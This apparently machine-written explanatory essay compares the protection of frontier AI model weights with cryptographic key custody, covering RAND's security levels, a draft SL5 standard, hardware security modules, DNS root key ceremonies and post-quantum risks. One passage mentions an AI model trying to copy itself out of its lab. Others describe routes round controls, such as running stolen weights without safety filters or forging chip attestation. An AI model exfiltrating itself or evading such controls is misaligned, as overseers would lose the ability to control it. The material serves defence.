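# Guarding frontier AI model weights with the methods used for cryptographic keys

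## What are model weights, who might steal them, and how well are they guarded?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A company trains a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through a network of simple calculations and repeatedly adjusting the numbers in that network to improve its outputs. The company stores the final numbers in files, and anyone who copies those files has the model.

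The companies that develop the most capable models, the frontier AI labs, therefore have a secret that would be ruinous to lose. Other organisations have protected such secrets for decades. Banks, the operators of the internet's naming system and certificate authorities (whose signatures browsers use to check that a website is genuine) depend on cryptographic keys, which are short secret numbers used to decrypt data or sign messages. They keep the most important keys in tamper-resistant devices, create them in front of witnesses and divide the power to use them among several people. Security specialists now propose similar measures for weights. These measures are harder to apply to weights, because a well-kept key can go unused for months, while the weights of a model that serves the public are in constant use on thousands of chips.

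### Weights, checkpoints and copies

A frontier model's weights take up terabytes of storage, according to RAND (2024). For example, a trillion weights stored at two bytes each fill two terabytes. RAND is an American nonprofit research organisation, and its study of weight security supplied much of the vocabulary that labs and policymakers now use.

A lab rarely has just one copy of a model's weights. During training it regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment, so that a hardware failure does not wipe out the whole run. A checkpoint from the last days of training is nearly as valuable to a thief as the finished model. The lab then trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. It saves checkpoints during these stages too, and the earliest of them may not yet refuse such requests.

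RAND considers five environments where a lab has to protect weights: the training cluster; the research environment, where staff adjust and study trained models; deployment inside the company; deployment to the public over the internet; and installations that a separate organisation runs on its own premises. Public deployment requires more copies because each group of servers that answers requests needs the full set of weights in its memory.

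The files are worth stealing because they give a thief the results of the training, data and research behind a model without having to pay for them. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, the thief needs computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the architecture, which is the layout of the network that the weights fit into. An engineer can memorise the architecture, and a thief might even infer it from the weights. The weights take up terabytes, far too much to memorise, which is one reason RAND judged them more practical to defend.

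A stolen copy also runs without the lab's supervision. Separate programs that screen requests and answers are part of what stops a public model from helping with a cyberattack, and a thief can run the model without them. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, is on general release, while its Mythos 5 goes only to invited organisations because of its hacking ability. The two have identical weights, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's reading of the company's latest account of its risks. They differ in their screening, so anyone who copied Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5.

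A lab cannot undo the theft of its model weights. A bank can revoke a leaked key and issue another, but anyone with a copy of the weights can keep running the model without the lab's permission, even after the lab trains a new one. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta language model that spread online in 2023 and a model from the French lab Mistral.

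Misuse of a running service is a lesser problem than theft of the weights, because the lab can cut off access to the service but not to a stolen copy. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for sending requests to a model. The key had given them about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and nobody took any weights.

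### The cryptography that weight security uses

Symmetric encryption scrambles a file with a key, and only someone who has the same key can unscramble it. The key is short, typically 256 bits (32 bytes), but there are about 10^77 possible keys of that length, far too many for any computer to try. Symmetric encryption is fast enough for terabytes of data, so it suits model weights. Its drawback is that the sender and recipient need the same key, and somebody has to get it to them safely.

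Public-key encryption removes that difficulty with a pair of keys. The owner publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. Because the method is slow, software mostly uses it to agree on or deliver a symmetric key, then encrypts the data with that key.

Digital signatures use a similar pair of keys. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. A valid signature shows that someone holding the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. A thief with the private key can forge anything it is used to authenticate, such as a software update, a login or the identity of a website.

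The cryptographic algorithms themselves are now in some doubt. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, urged organisations to move as soon as possible to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of public-key and signature methods. A lab that encrypts its weights will have to switch too, though a better algorithm won't protect the weights if someone leaves the key exposed.

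Security engineers also distinguish between data at rest, which sits in storage, data in transit, which moves across a network, and data in use, which is in a chip's memory while a program works on it. Encryption protects data well at rest and in transit. Protecting weights in use is harder because an ordinary chip needs them unencrypted before it can calculate with them.

A lab that encrypts two terabytes of weights only has to guard a 32-byte key while the weights stay encrypted. There is long experience in guarding keys, and special equipment for it, above all the hardware security module (HSM), a device that uses a key internally and does not release it. This protection lasts only until a machine decrypts the weights to run them. From then on, an attacker who controls that machine can take the weights without the key.

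### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people for the 2024 study, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and 6 government information security specialists working in national security. From the interviews and the published record, they listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. They included a vector if they found evidence of real-world use, if several experts testified to uses that are not public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. The categories include ordinary hacking, stolen passwords, eavesdropping, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins.

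Several attack vectors matter especially if weights are to be protected like cryptographic keys. One category is attacks on the access control system itself, which exploit flaws in encryption or login methods, use planted backdoors, or steal the secret material on which a security protocol depends. The system treats an attacker who has that material as a legitimate user. RAND also lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data". A lab that guards its main store of weights with every available protection can still lose the model through a forgotten checkpoint on a research server. RAND therefore regards gathering all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems as a precondition for many other controls.

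RAND's category of human intelligence covers bribery, extortion, placing an agent among a lab's job candidates, and access that the organisation has approved. Insiders also figure in many of the other categories, since an employee can plant a device or misuse a credential more easily than a stranger can. The experts disagreed about most of the exotic threats, sometimes sharply, but they generally agreed that the risk from insiders is significant and deserves a large effort.

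RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, each with all the abilities of the classes below it. The experts then rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely an operation of each class would be to carry out each attack against an average technology company with only basic defences. Five security levels are based on these classes, and a system at a given level can probably stop attackers of the matching class.

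| Level | What it should stop | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attacks (OC2) | Individual professionals, and capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
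| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | The rare, very costly efforts of the most advanced states |

RAND describes a benchmark system with concrete measures for each level. It assigns each measure to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it counters. At SL1, a lab encrypts its weights as best it can and logs access. At SL2, it stores them only on servers, never on laptops, and keeps all encryption keys in a dedicated key management system. SL3 is the first level designed with insiders in mind. Authorized staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and more than one person must approve sensitive actions. At SL4, RAND adds isolated storage, hardware-enforced limits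 on outgoing data and, where the chips support it, confidential computing, which runs a program in a hardware-isolated area designed to keep the machine's operator from reading it.

RAND offers these benchmarks as a starting point for security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. No one certifies labs as meeting SL3, so placing a lab on the scale is a matter of judgement. The scores behind the levels are rough averages of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. They agreed much more about the weaker attackers than about the two strongest classes, so the lower levels are more reliable than the upper ones. RAND suspects that any error lies in underestimating what states can do, because most of their operations never become public and a government that has already built its tools can use them on another target at little extra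 cost.

### The draft standard for SL5

RAND described what SL5 should achieve, and the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to specify how to build it. In March 2026 it published version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). About 100 people take part in the task force's technical work, including security engineers from frontier labs, government security specialists and data centre operators. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, but state that contributors do not necessarily endorse the contents.

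Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker comparable to an operation of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art. The operation can spend years on the task, has a budget of up to $1 billion, and can draw on infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. RAND considered only the copying or mimicry of weights, whereas Thiergart and colleagues also want to keep an adversary from tampering with a model or disabling it, and they extend the protection to research software and to the model's inputs and outputs. They treat an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the lab as a kind of insider threat, though version 0.1 of their draft contains no measures specific to it.

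The task force wants labs to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. The first draft therefore concentrates on buildings, specialised chips and vetted staff, which take years to arrange. Weights would be kept in "weight enclaves" inside a network with no outside connection, encrypted everywhere except within the chip that computes with them. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current commercial chips fall short of this. They also leave open whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government help.

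A network with no outside connection cannot serve customers over the internet. The draft's main use case is therefore a lab close to automating AI research, where a model's value comes increasingly from work inside the company. Isolation conflicts less with constant use at such a lab, because the users can work inside the isolated network. The conflict is just as severe as before for a model with millions of customers. The draft is also only a proposal, which its authors expect to revise significantly and labs are free to ignore.

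### Where the labs stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic remain highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Faisal relates that two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper both companies are at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both labs' security practices, said on the record that "Anthropic and OpenAI are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

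Anthropic disputed the description of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. The objection has some merit, because outside assessors cannot see many of the measures that separate SL2 from SL3, such as the software through which staff reach the weights or the rules for approving access, and so may miss good controls as easily as bad ones. Reuters, which reported the story, could not independently verify it. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

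Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has an appendix on weight security, which ai.rud.is summarises. Anthropic designed its current protections, called ASL-3 (a level on its own scale, distinct from RAND's SL3), to guard against cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage. Their scope excludes sophisticated insiders and states that use novel chains of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher bar of guarding against these attackers.

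The exclusion of insiders is broader than it sounds. Anthropic's May 2025 safety policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. If the term still has that meaning, the exclusion covers the people best placed to take the weights. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to stop insiders, including disgruntled employees. A lab could therefore meet all its ASL-3 goals and still fall short of SL3, and one would expect its security to be roughly "just below SL3". That inference does not depend on the anonymous sources or on RAND's view from outside.

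Several of the ten controls that Anthropic lists would also hinder an insider or a state, even where such attackers are out of scope. The company limits how much data can leave its systems, requires two people to approve access to weights, lets only approved programs run, and requires users of privileged cloud accounts to reauthenticate every hour. Other controls include hardware security keys for logging in, divided networks and central monitoring for unusual activity. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the controls work, because Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten and, according to ai.rud.is, does not identify which six.

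Anthropic expects guarding model weights to get harder. New computing capacity comes online at providers whose security is uneven, and each addition gives attackers another place to try. AI models, which help attackers as well as defenders, improve faster than defences mature. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as labs verify customers more strictly and make it harder to imitate a model by collecting its answers. The company's recommendations for the industry already go beyond its own current protections. The commentator thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now recommends industry-wide protection at RAND's SL4 level against insiders, including the chief executive.

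Money and speed both stand in the way of better security. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) lists the improvements Rosen has in mind: isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting employees' access to sensitive information. Each of them could slow the development of the models that the labs are competing to build. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs could do far more and that government should require it.

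## How do organisations keep a cryptographic key that must never leak?

The standard guide to keeping cryptographic keys is Special Publication 800-57, *Recommendation for Key Management*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It recommends precautions for each stage of a key's life, from creation to destruction. The best-documented example is the key at the top of the internet's naming system, whose operators publish their rules, the scripts they follow and film of the key in use.

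### The life of a key

Generating a key requires a good source of random numbers, because an attacker who can narrow down the possible keys can try them all. From 2006 to 2008, a programming error in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, limited it to about 32,000 different keys of each type and size. In 2017, researchers found that even officially certified security chips, made by the German company Infineon, produced keys with a hidden mathematical structure that made many of them breakable. The flaw affected some 750,000 Estonian identity cards.

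The main danger in storage is a copy that nobody knows about. A key on an ordinary server can end up in a nightly backup, a log file or a programmer's source code. Organisations therefore keep their most valuable keys in HSMs and encrypt, or "wrap", their other keys with a better-guarded key.

A key is also at risk while it is in use. An intruder who can send requests to the system holding the key can obtain signatures or decrypted data without ever seeing the key. Faulty software can also reveal the key itself. Sony signed PlayStation 3 software with a method that needs a new random number for every signature, but used the same number each time. In 2010, hackers calculated the private key from the signatures. NIST recommends that each key have a single purpose and a limited working life, called the cryptoperiod. It suggests one to three years for a private signing key. A short cryptoperiod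 limits the time attackers have to break a key and the damage from a stolen one.

Backing up a key protects against losing it, but every copy is one more thing to steal. How much an organisation needs a backup depends on the key. An organisation that loses a signing key can create another and tell everyone to trust the new one, but if it loses the only key to an encrypted archive, it can no longer read the archive.

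Rotation replaces a key on schedule, and revocation withdraws one early, usually because someone may have stolen it. Both require notifying everyone who relies on the key. A computer that misses the notice may stop working after a rotation, and after a revocation it will continue to accept the key from a thief. Revocation also can't recover data the thief has already decrypted.

To destroy a key, an organisation has to destroy every copy, including those in backups and on retired equipment. Deleting the file may not be enough, because deletion often leaves the contents on the disk. NIST also defines a "compromised" state for keys that an unauthorised person may have obtained. A key in that state can never return to normal use, even if nobody can prove it was stolen.

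### Inside a hardware security module

A hardware security module (HSM) is a small, specialised computer, usually a circuit board or a sealed box. It generates a key internally from physical noise in its circuits and marks it as not allowed to leave in readable form. A program that needs a signature sends the HSM its credentials and a short fingerprint, or hash, of the data. The HSM checks the credentials, calculates the signature internally and returns it. For decryption, the program sends encrypted data and the HSM returns readable data.

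A program that uses a hardware security module (HSM) never holds the key itself, so an intruder who takes over the program's server can misuse the key only while the access lasts. This temporary access is still a serious weakness, because an HSM will sign a fraudulent request that arrives with valid credentials. Organisations therefore have to control who can make requests as carefully as they protect the device.

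The better HSMs also resist physical tampering. A mesh of fine conductors may surround the circuits, and if a drill or probe breaks it, the device erases its keys. Other sensors detect abnormal temperatures and voltages, which attackers use to make chips malfunction and reveal secrets. The HSM erases the keys even if the trigger was accidental, so its owner needs a backup.

Buyers compare these defences using FIPS 140-3, a US government standard based on an international one. Accredited laboratories test a device, and a joint US and Canadian programme issues the certificate. The standard has four levels, each adding to the requirements of the level below.

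| Level | What the laboratory tests |
|---|---|
| 1 | The device or program uses approved algorithms correctly. Hardware needs only ordinary production-grade parts, and software alone can qualify. |
| 2 | Tampering leaves visible evidence, for example on seals or coatings. Operators must log in to a role, such as administrator. |
| 3 | A strong enclosure resists intrusion, and the device erases its keys if someone opens a cover. Operators log in as individuals. Secret keys enter or leave only in encrypted form, in separate parts or over a trusted channel. |
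| 4 | The device detects penetration from any direction and erases its keys. It protects itself against abnormal temperatures and voltages and against deliberately induced faults, and operators need more than one proof of identity. |

A certificate applies to a particular version of a product in a particular configuration. It does not cover the building around the device or the people allowed to use it.

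### The root key of the internet's naming system

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses of computers. DNSSEC adds digital signatures so an attacker can't pass off a false address as genuine. The signatures form a chain from each signed name up to the root zone, the list of servers responsible for endings such as .com and .nl. The root key signing key (KSK) is at the top of this chain. Computers that check DNSSEC signatures have the public half of the KSK built in, so a thief with the private half could start a false chain that those computers would accept.

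The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) manages the root key through its IANA department. Verisign signs the root zone every day with a second key, and the root key signs only the short list of public keys that includes Verisign's. Because the root key signs so little, it can stay in HSMs with no network connection. NLnet Labs' *Supporting DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* explains that this isolation makes ceremonies necessary, since people have to bring the offline device new material to sign.

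IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires a hardware security module (HSM) certified to either level 4 of the older FIPS 140-2 standard or level 3 of FIPS 140-3. Devices still under review for FIPS 140-3 also qualify. The newer option permits weaker physical defences in the device, so protection depends more on the building and the safes.

IANA keeps the HSMs at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each site has seven "crypto officers", volunteers from the internet community who cannot be affiliated with ICANN or Verisign. Three of the seven must take part to activate an HSM. Seven other volunteers hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and IANA needs five of the shares to rebuild that key after a disaster. Each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share.

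The same policy covers the backups. When IANA creates a new root key, it exports encrypted copies onto two smartcards or two backup HSMs for each site, seals them in signed, tamper-evident bags and sends them with its own trusted staff. IANA cannot put the key into service until every copy is safely stored. If it loses track of a package on the way, it must treat the key as compromised and never use it, whether or not anyone opened the bag. Discarding the key then causes little disruption because nobody relies on it yet.

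### A ceremony, step by step

IANA usually holds four key signing ceremonies a year. A month or two before each one, Verisign generates a file of the public keys that need signatures for the next quarter, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). Verisign securely sends this file, called a key signing request, to IANA, which writes a script for the ceremony.

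IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets out the roles in a key ceremony. A ceremony administrator carries out the steps, an internal witness keeps the record, and safe security controllers open the safes. The crypto officers, outside witnesses and auditors watch. The administrator may not work alone in the secure area.

The participants pass through several locked areas to reach the ceremony room. Two controllers each open a different safe, one containing the HSMs and the other the safe deposit boxes that hold the officers' smartcards. According to APNIC's *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021), each box needs two physical keys, one held by IANA and the other by the crypto officer. The participants check the serial number on each tamper-evident bag against the record of the previous ceremony.

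The administrator then boots a laptop with no hard disk from a DVD and compares the software's hash with the published one. The crypto officers hand over their smartcards, and the administrator inserts them into the HSM one at a time. IANA sets the PIN on every card to 11223344 and publishes it in its policy. The PIN is a formality because the protection comes from requiring three independent people to bring their cards and stay while the HSM is active.

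The administrator next reads out the hash of the signing request, and Verisign's representative confirms that it matches the file Verisign sent. The HSM then produces a series of signatures to cover the coming quarter, each valid for no more than 21 days. The administrator copies them onto a memory stick for Verisign, shuts down the HSM and seals everything in new bags. The controllers lock the bags in the safes.

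Anyone can watch the live broadcast, and IANA publishes records afterwards. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* lists a typical set: the script, a copy annotated with what happened, footage from three cameras, the laptop's operating system with its hash, and logs from the laptop and the HSM. That ceremony was scheduled for four and a half hours, but its three signing operations began within 13 minutes of one another, according to the log timestamps. Nearly all the remaining time in a ceremony goes to controlling access to the key and creating evidence.

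### The jammed safe and the pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony, a safe lock failed while staff in El Segundo were upgrading it. The lock accepted the combination, but the bolt did not move. In *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, Davies (2020) announced on behalf of IANA that the ceremony was postponed, and noted that a complete replica of the facility, located in Virginia, could take over. IANA decided to drill the safe open instead. Kühne, in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*, reports that the work took about 20 hours over two days, partly because drilling set off the lock's own defences.

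The ceremony began just over three days late, and internet users noticed nothing. It produced signatures for April to June, so IANA still had about six weeks before they were needed. When people use a secret only four times a year, they have time for that kind of repair.

The pandemic was harder to plan around because IANA had deliberately chosen crypto officers from different parts of the world, and in April 2020 they could not travel. The existing signatures ran only to the end of June. Murphy (2020) reported in *Coronavirus could cause "high risk of widespread outages", ICANN says* that ICANN's board saw a "high risk of widespread outages" in the naming system without new signatures.

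ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains how the organisation held its 23 April ceremony with seven people in the facility. Four crypto officers had each transferred their credentials to a different ICANN staff member, and they watched by video. The participants produced nine months of signatures instead of three so that nobody would have to travel again that year.

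This arrangement weakened the system's main protection against insiders. Activating an HSM takes three credentials, and ICANN's employees now had four, although the rules reserve them for people outside the organisation. The board's approval, the separate transfers and the live broadcast reduced the risk of abuse but did not restore the officers' independence. The extra signatures also had a drawback, because they commit ICANN in advance to the keys they cover, so IANA allows them only with the consent of both operators' executives and withholds the later ones from Verisign until closer to when they are needed.

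### Changing the root key

Until October 2026 the root key had changed only once. The original entered service in July 2010, and its successor, KSK-2017, replaced it on 11 October 2018 and served for exactly eight years. Both lasted far longer than the one to three years that NIST suggests for a signing key. According to its *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, IANA now aims to change the key every three years to keep software and staff ready for changes.

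Replacing the key is difficult because many computers have the old public key built in. IANA published the new key, KSK-2024, in January 2025, 21 months before it was due to start signing. Some computers update automatically by watching for a new key signed with the current one, which they begin to trust after 30 days. Others depend on software updates or on an administrator remembering to make the change.

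IANA first generated a different candidate, KSK-2023, and installed it at both sites. It then abandoned that key and created KSK-2024 the following year as it introduced a new make of HSM. The changeover took place as planned on 11 October 2026, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry. ICANN announced its completion four days later, but was still assessing reports that some systems had been affected. Nobody needed to open a safe on the day of the changeover, because the August ceremony had already produced the signatures for October to December.

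The old key is still needed because, under the automatic update system, a key must sign its own revocation. IANA plans to revoke it on 11 January 2027 and remove it from the root zone on 22 March. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* schedules its deletion for 29 April and the creation of the next key, KSK-2027, for the following day. The old key must be deleted from more than one machine. After the first key change, IANA deleted the original key at one site in May 2019 and at the other in August, and destroyed old HSMs on both occasions.

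### What outsiders can check

Anyone watching a ceremony can check that the participants followed the script, that the hashes read aloud match the published files, and that the signatures work. The auditors and crypto officers can also inspect the seals and serial numbers on the bags. To misuse the key during a ceremony, an insider would have to deceive or recruit people from several organisations in front of the cameras. Outsiders therefore have good reason to believe that, during the ceremony they watched, the key signed only what the record shows.

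No ceremony can prove that a secret has never leaked, because copying a key leaves the original unchanged. The films do not cover the months between ceremonies, when outsiders depend on the seals, access records and auditors. No one in the room can look inside the HSM either. If its manufacturer had rigged the random number generator, even a perfect ceremony would produce a weak key, as the Infineon flaw did by accident. An attacker with a stolen key might also show forged signatures only to a few chosen victims, so the absence of public forgeries is weak evidence that the key is safe.

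### When the mathematics fails

Custody protects a private key from theft, but not from someone who can calculate it from the public key. The root key is a 2,048-bit RSA key, so its security depends on the difficulty of factoring a number about 617 digits long that is public by design. An attacker who could factor that number could calculate the private key without opening the safes in El Segundo.

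Cryptographers have long expected a large quantum computer to break RSA and the elliptic-curve methods that have replaced it in much of the internet. AI has now raised the same problem. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that each company's researchers had found flaws in some cryptographic methods used online while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, so a software patch cannot remove them. The companies reported the flaws to the US government and are withholding their methods.

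These discoveries prompted the NSA's warning of 2 December. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed to the Financial Times that a new and valid discovery had been made. Whitehouse, the US agencies and the two companies all say the threat is not immediate.

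CircleID's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Cryptographic Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* states that the affected algorithms remain undisclosed, and the joint statement does not name them. The best clue is the recommended remedy, NIST's post-quantum standards, which replace public-key methods for agreeing on keys and making signatures. The companies say these standards rest on different mathematics. Adopting them would not repair a symmetric cipher, which suggests that the weaknesses are in today's public-key methods.

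The evidence does not settle which public-key methods are at risk. The NSA told operators of national security systems to remove several methods, including some that secure websites, sign software and support cryptocurrencies. It accepted 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change. This guidance does not establish that elliptic curves are less safe than RSA. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that it does not describe the listed methods as broken, and that none of them had been approved for those systems.

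On 30 November Anthropic announced that its models had found a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the post-quantum standards. The attack improves on existing methods only for keys much larger than those in use, and is considerably slower at current sizes, according to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026). Anthropic still recommends both standards. The announcement has caused some confusion, but according to the joint statement, this work is unrelated to the weaknesses reported to the government.

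Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the new algorithms as permanent. The NSA wants organisations to build in "cryptographic agility", the ability to swap algorithms quickly when someone finds a mathematical shortcut (Sabin, 2026, *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*). An organisation can also combine an old method with a new one when agreeing on a key, so that an attacker has to break both.

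The official deadlines predate the December warning. A presidential order of June 2026 gave US agencies until 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems with post-quantum methods, until 2031 to replace the signatures, and until 2035 to finish the migration. Anthropic and OpenAI now intend to complete their own migrations in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned, and to migrate critical systems sooner.

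### What this means for stored and moving weights

A lab encrypts large files such as weights with a symmetric cipher, normally the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Nothing in the December disclosures indicates a weakness in AES. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) reports results that Claude obtained in July against reduced versions of the cipher. Cryptographers routinely attack these versions to measure the full cipher's safety margin, and the findings compromised no system in use. AES is also much less vulnerable to quantum computers than RSA is. A thief who takes only an encrypted checkpoint should therefore be unable to use it.

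The danger lies in the public-key methods used around the encrypted file. When a lab sends weights between data centres, the two ends typically use a public-key exchange to agree on the symmetric key for the transfer. An eavesdropper can record the exchange and the encrypted traffic, then decrypt the traffic once an attack on the exchange becomes practical. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. Replacing the key exchange protects later transfers but not those already recorded, so a lab gains by replacing it on these links first.

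Wrapped keys carry a similar risk. In envelope encryption, a lab encrypts its weights with one key, then wraps that key by encrypting it with a better guarded one. Many key management services use a symmetric method for both steps, which the suspected weaknesses would not affect. If the second step uses a public-key method, an attacker who breaks it recovers the key to the weights. The lab can fix this quickly by wrapping the short key again with a secure method, without re-encrypting the weights. However, this would not help after a suspected theft, because anyone who had copied both the encrypted weights and the old wrapped key could still attack those copies.

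In chip attestation, a server chip signs a statement about what it is and which software it is running, and a key service releases the decryption key only after checking that signature. Current server processors from Intel and AMD and AI chips from Nvidia use elliptic-curve signatures for this. An attacker who could forge these signatures could pass off a machine they control as a genuine, protected chip and receive the key to the weights. The attacker would have to do this while the key service still accepts elliptic-curve signatures, so old recordings would not help.

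Replacing those signatures may take longer than replacing the key exchange. A lab can change the software on its own network links, but the attestation keys are fixed in the chips at manufacture, and only the manufacturer can provide a new scheme. The NSA has warned that equipment bought without quantum-resistant protection could remain vulnerable for its whole working life and need costly replacement. Labs buying chips by the hundred thousand now have reason to settle the attestation method before they order.

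## How do model weights differ from a cryptographic key?

The root key of the internet's naming system is easier to protect than model weights because one device can create, store and use it, and nobody ever needs to read it. None of this is true of weights. But weights are much larger than a key, which gives labs a defence that doesn't work for keys.

| Property | Cryptographic key | Model weights | Custody methods that survive | Custody methods that fail |
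|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 32 bytes to a few kilobytes | Terabytes | Encrypting the files and guarding the short key | Keeping the whole secret in an HSM or on smartcards |
| Creation | Seconds, inside one device | Months, on thousands of chips | A ceremony for the encryption key, or for moving a finished model into storage | Witnessing the creation of the secret itself |
| Need to look inside | None | Researchers adjust and study the numbers | Confining that work to isolated systems | A device that never releases the secret |
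| Working copies | A few, at known sites | At least one for each group of servers | An inventory, and approval for each new copy | Safes, sealed bags and a quorum for every use |
| Use by a thief | A forged signature has to reach somebody, who may notice | The thief can run the model in private | Access logs and alarms at the lab | Learning of the theft from the misuse |
| Rotation and revocation | The owner can replace the key and declare the old one invalid | A stolen copy keeps working | Cancelling credentials, and destroying the key to encrypted copies | Revoking the weights |

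### Making, studying and running a model

IANA can film the creation of a root key because it takes place in one room in one morning. Model weights, by contrast, change at every step of training for months, and the lab saves checkpoints throughout. Witnesses could watch staff encrypt the finished model and lock away the key, but they couldn't vouch for the checkpoints that hundreds of machines had already written.

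A hardware security module (HSM) can keep a key from everyone, including its owner, because nobody has a reason to read it. Labs, however, have four kinds of work that require direct access to weights, according to Thiergart and colleagues: training, inference (running the model), fine-tuning (adjusting it with further training) and mechanistic interpretability (studying the calculations inside it). Their draft standard for Security Level 5 (SL5) confines all four to weight enclaves, so the weights are in effect kept inside a building rather than a device. Only software that the lab has tested and signed can run in these enclaves.

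A hardware security module (HSM) protects a key more strongly than a research enclave protects model weights. The HSM accepts a short list of fixed commands, while the enclave runs programs that people keep rewriting, and any new program might leak something. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker could combine several permitted operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone. Current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

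Weights are also harder to guard because there are more copies of them. IANA keeps the root key at two sites. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists its main commercial models as available through its own service and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A separate version for national security customers runs in Amazon's classified clouds. Three crypto officers can approve each use of the root key because it is used only four times a year, but people cannot approve every request to a chatbot. They can approve new copies of the weights, which are made much less often than requests.

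A thief can also use stolen weights in private, running the model on their own computers for years without contacting the lab. A forged signature, by contrast, is useless until somebody receives it, and the recipient may keep it as evidence. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested a partial remedy: forensic watermarks, which are hidden marks in the weights that identify a copy's origin. They found the marks cheap and reasonably robust. However, the lab must obtain the stolen copy to check it, and an intelligence agency that keeps the model to itself will not provide it.

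### Why nobody can revoke stolen weights

The owner of a stolen signing key can make it worthless by revoking it, which tells browsers, computers and people to stop accepting its signatures. The thief's copy still produces mathematically valid signatures, but a signature is valuable only because others accept it. Revocation can be slow, but it can succeed completely.

Stolen weights work without anyone else accepting them. A thief can run the model on their own computers with their own prompts, so the lab has nobody it can notify to reject the weights.

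Revoking a decryption key does not protect files that a thief has already decrypted. Model weights are more like those files than like the key, because a lab cannot regain control of them once a thief has a readable copy.

A lab can still revoke access until a thief has both the weights and the means of reading them. It can cancel a stolen credential, as Anthropic did after the misuse of Mythos Preview. If a thief has taken only encrypted weights, the lab can destroy the key or refuse to release it. Chips designed for confidential computing may extend this protection to weights in use.

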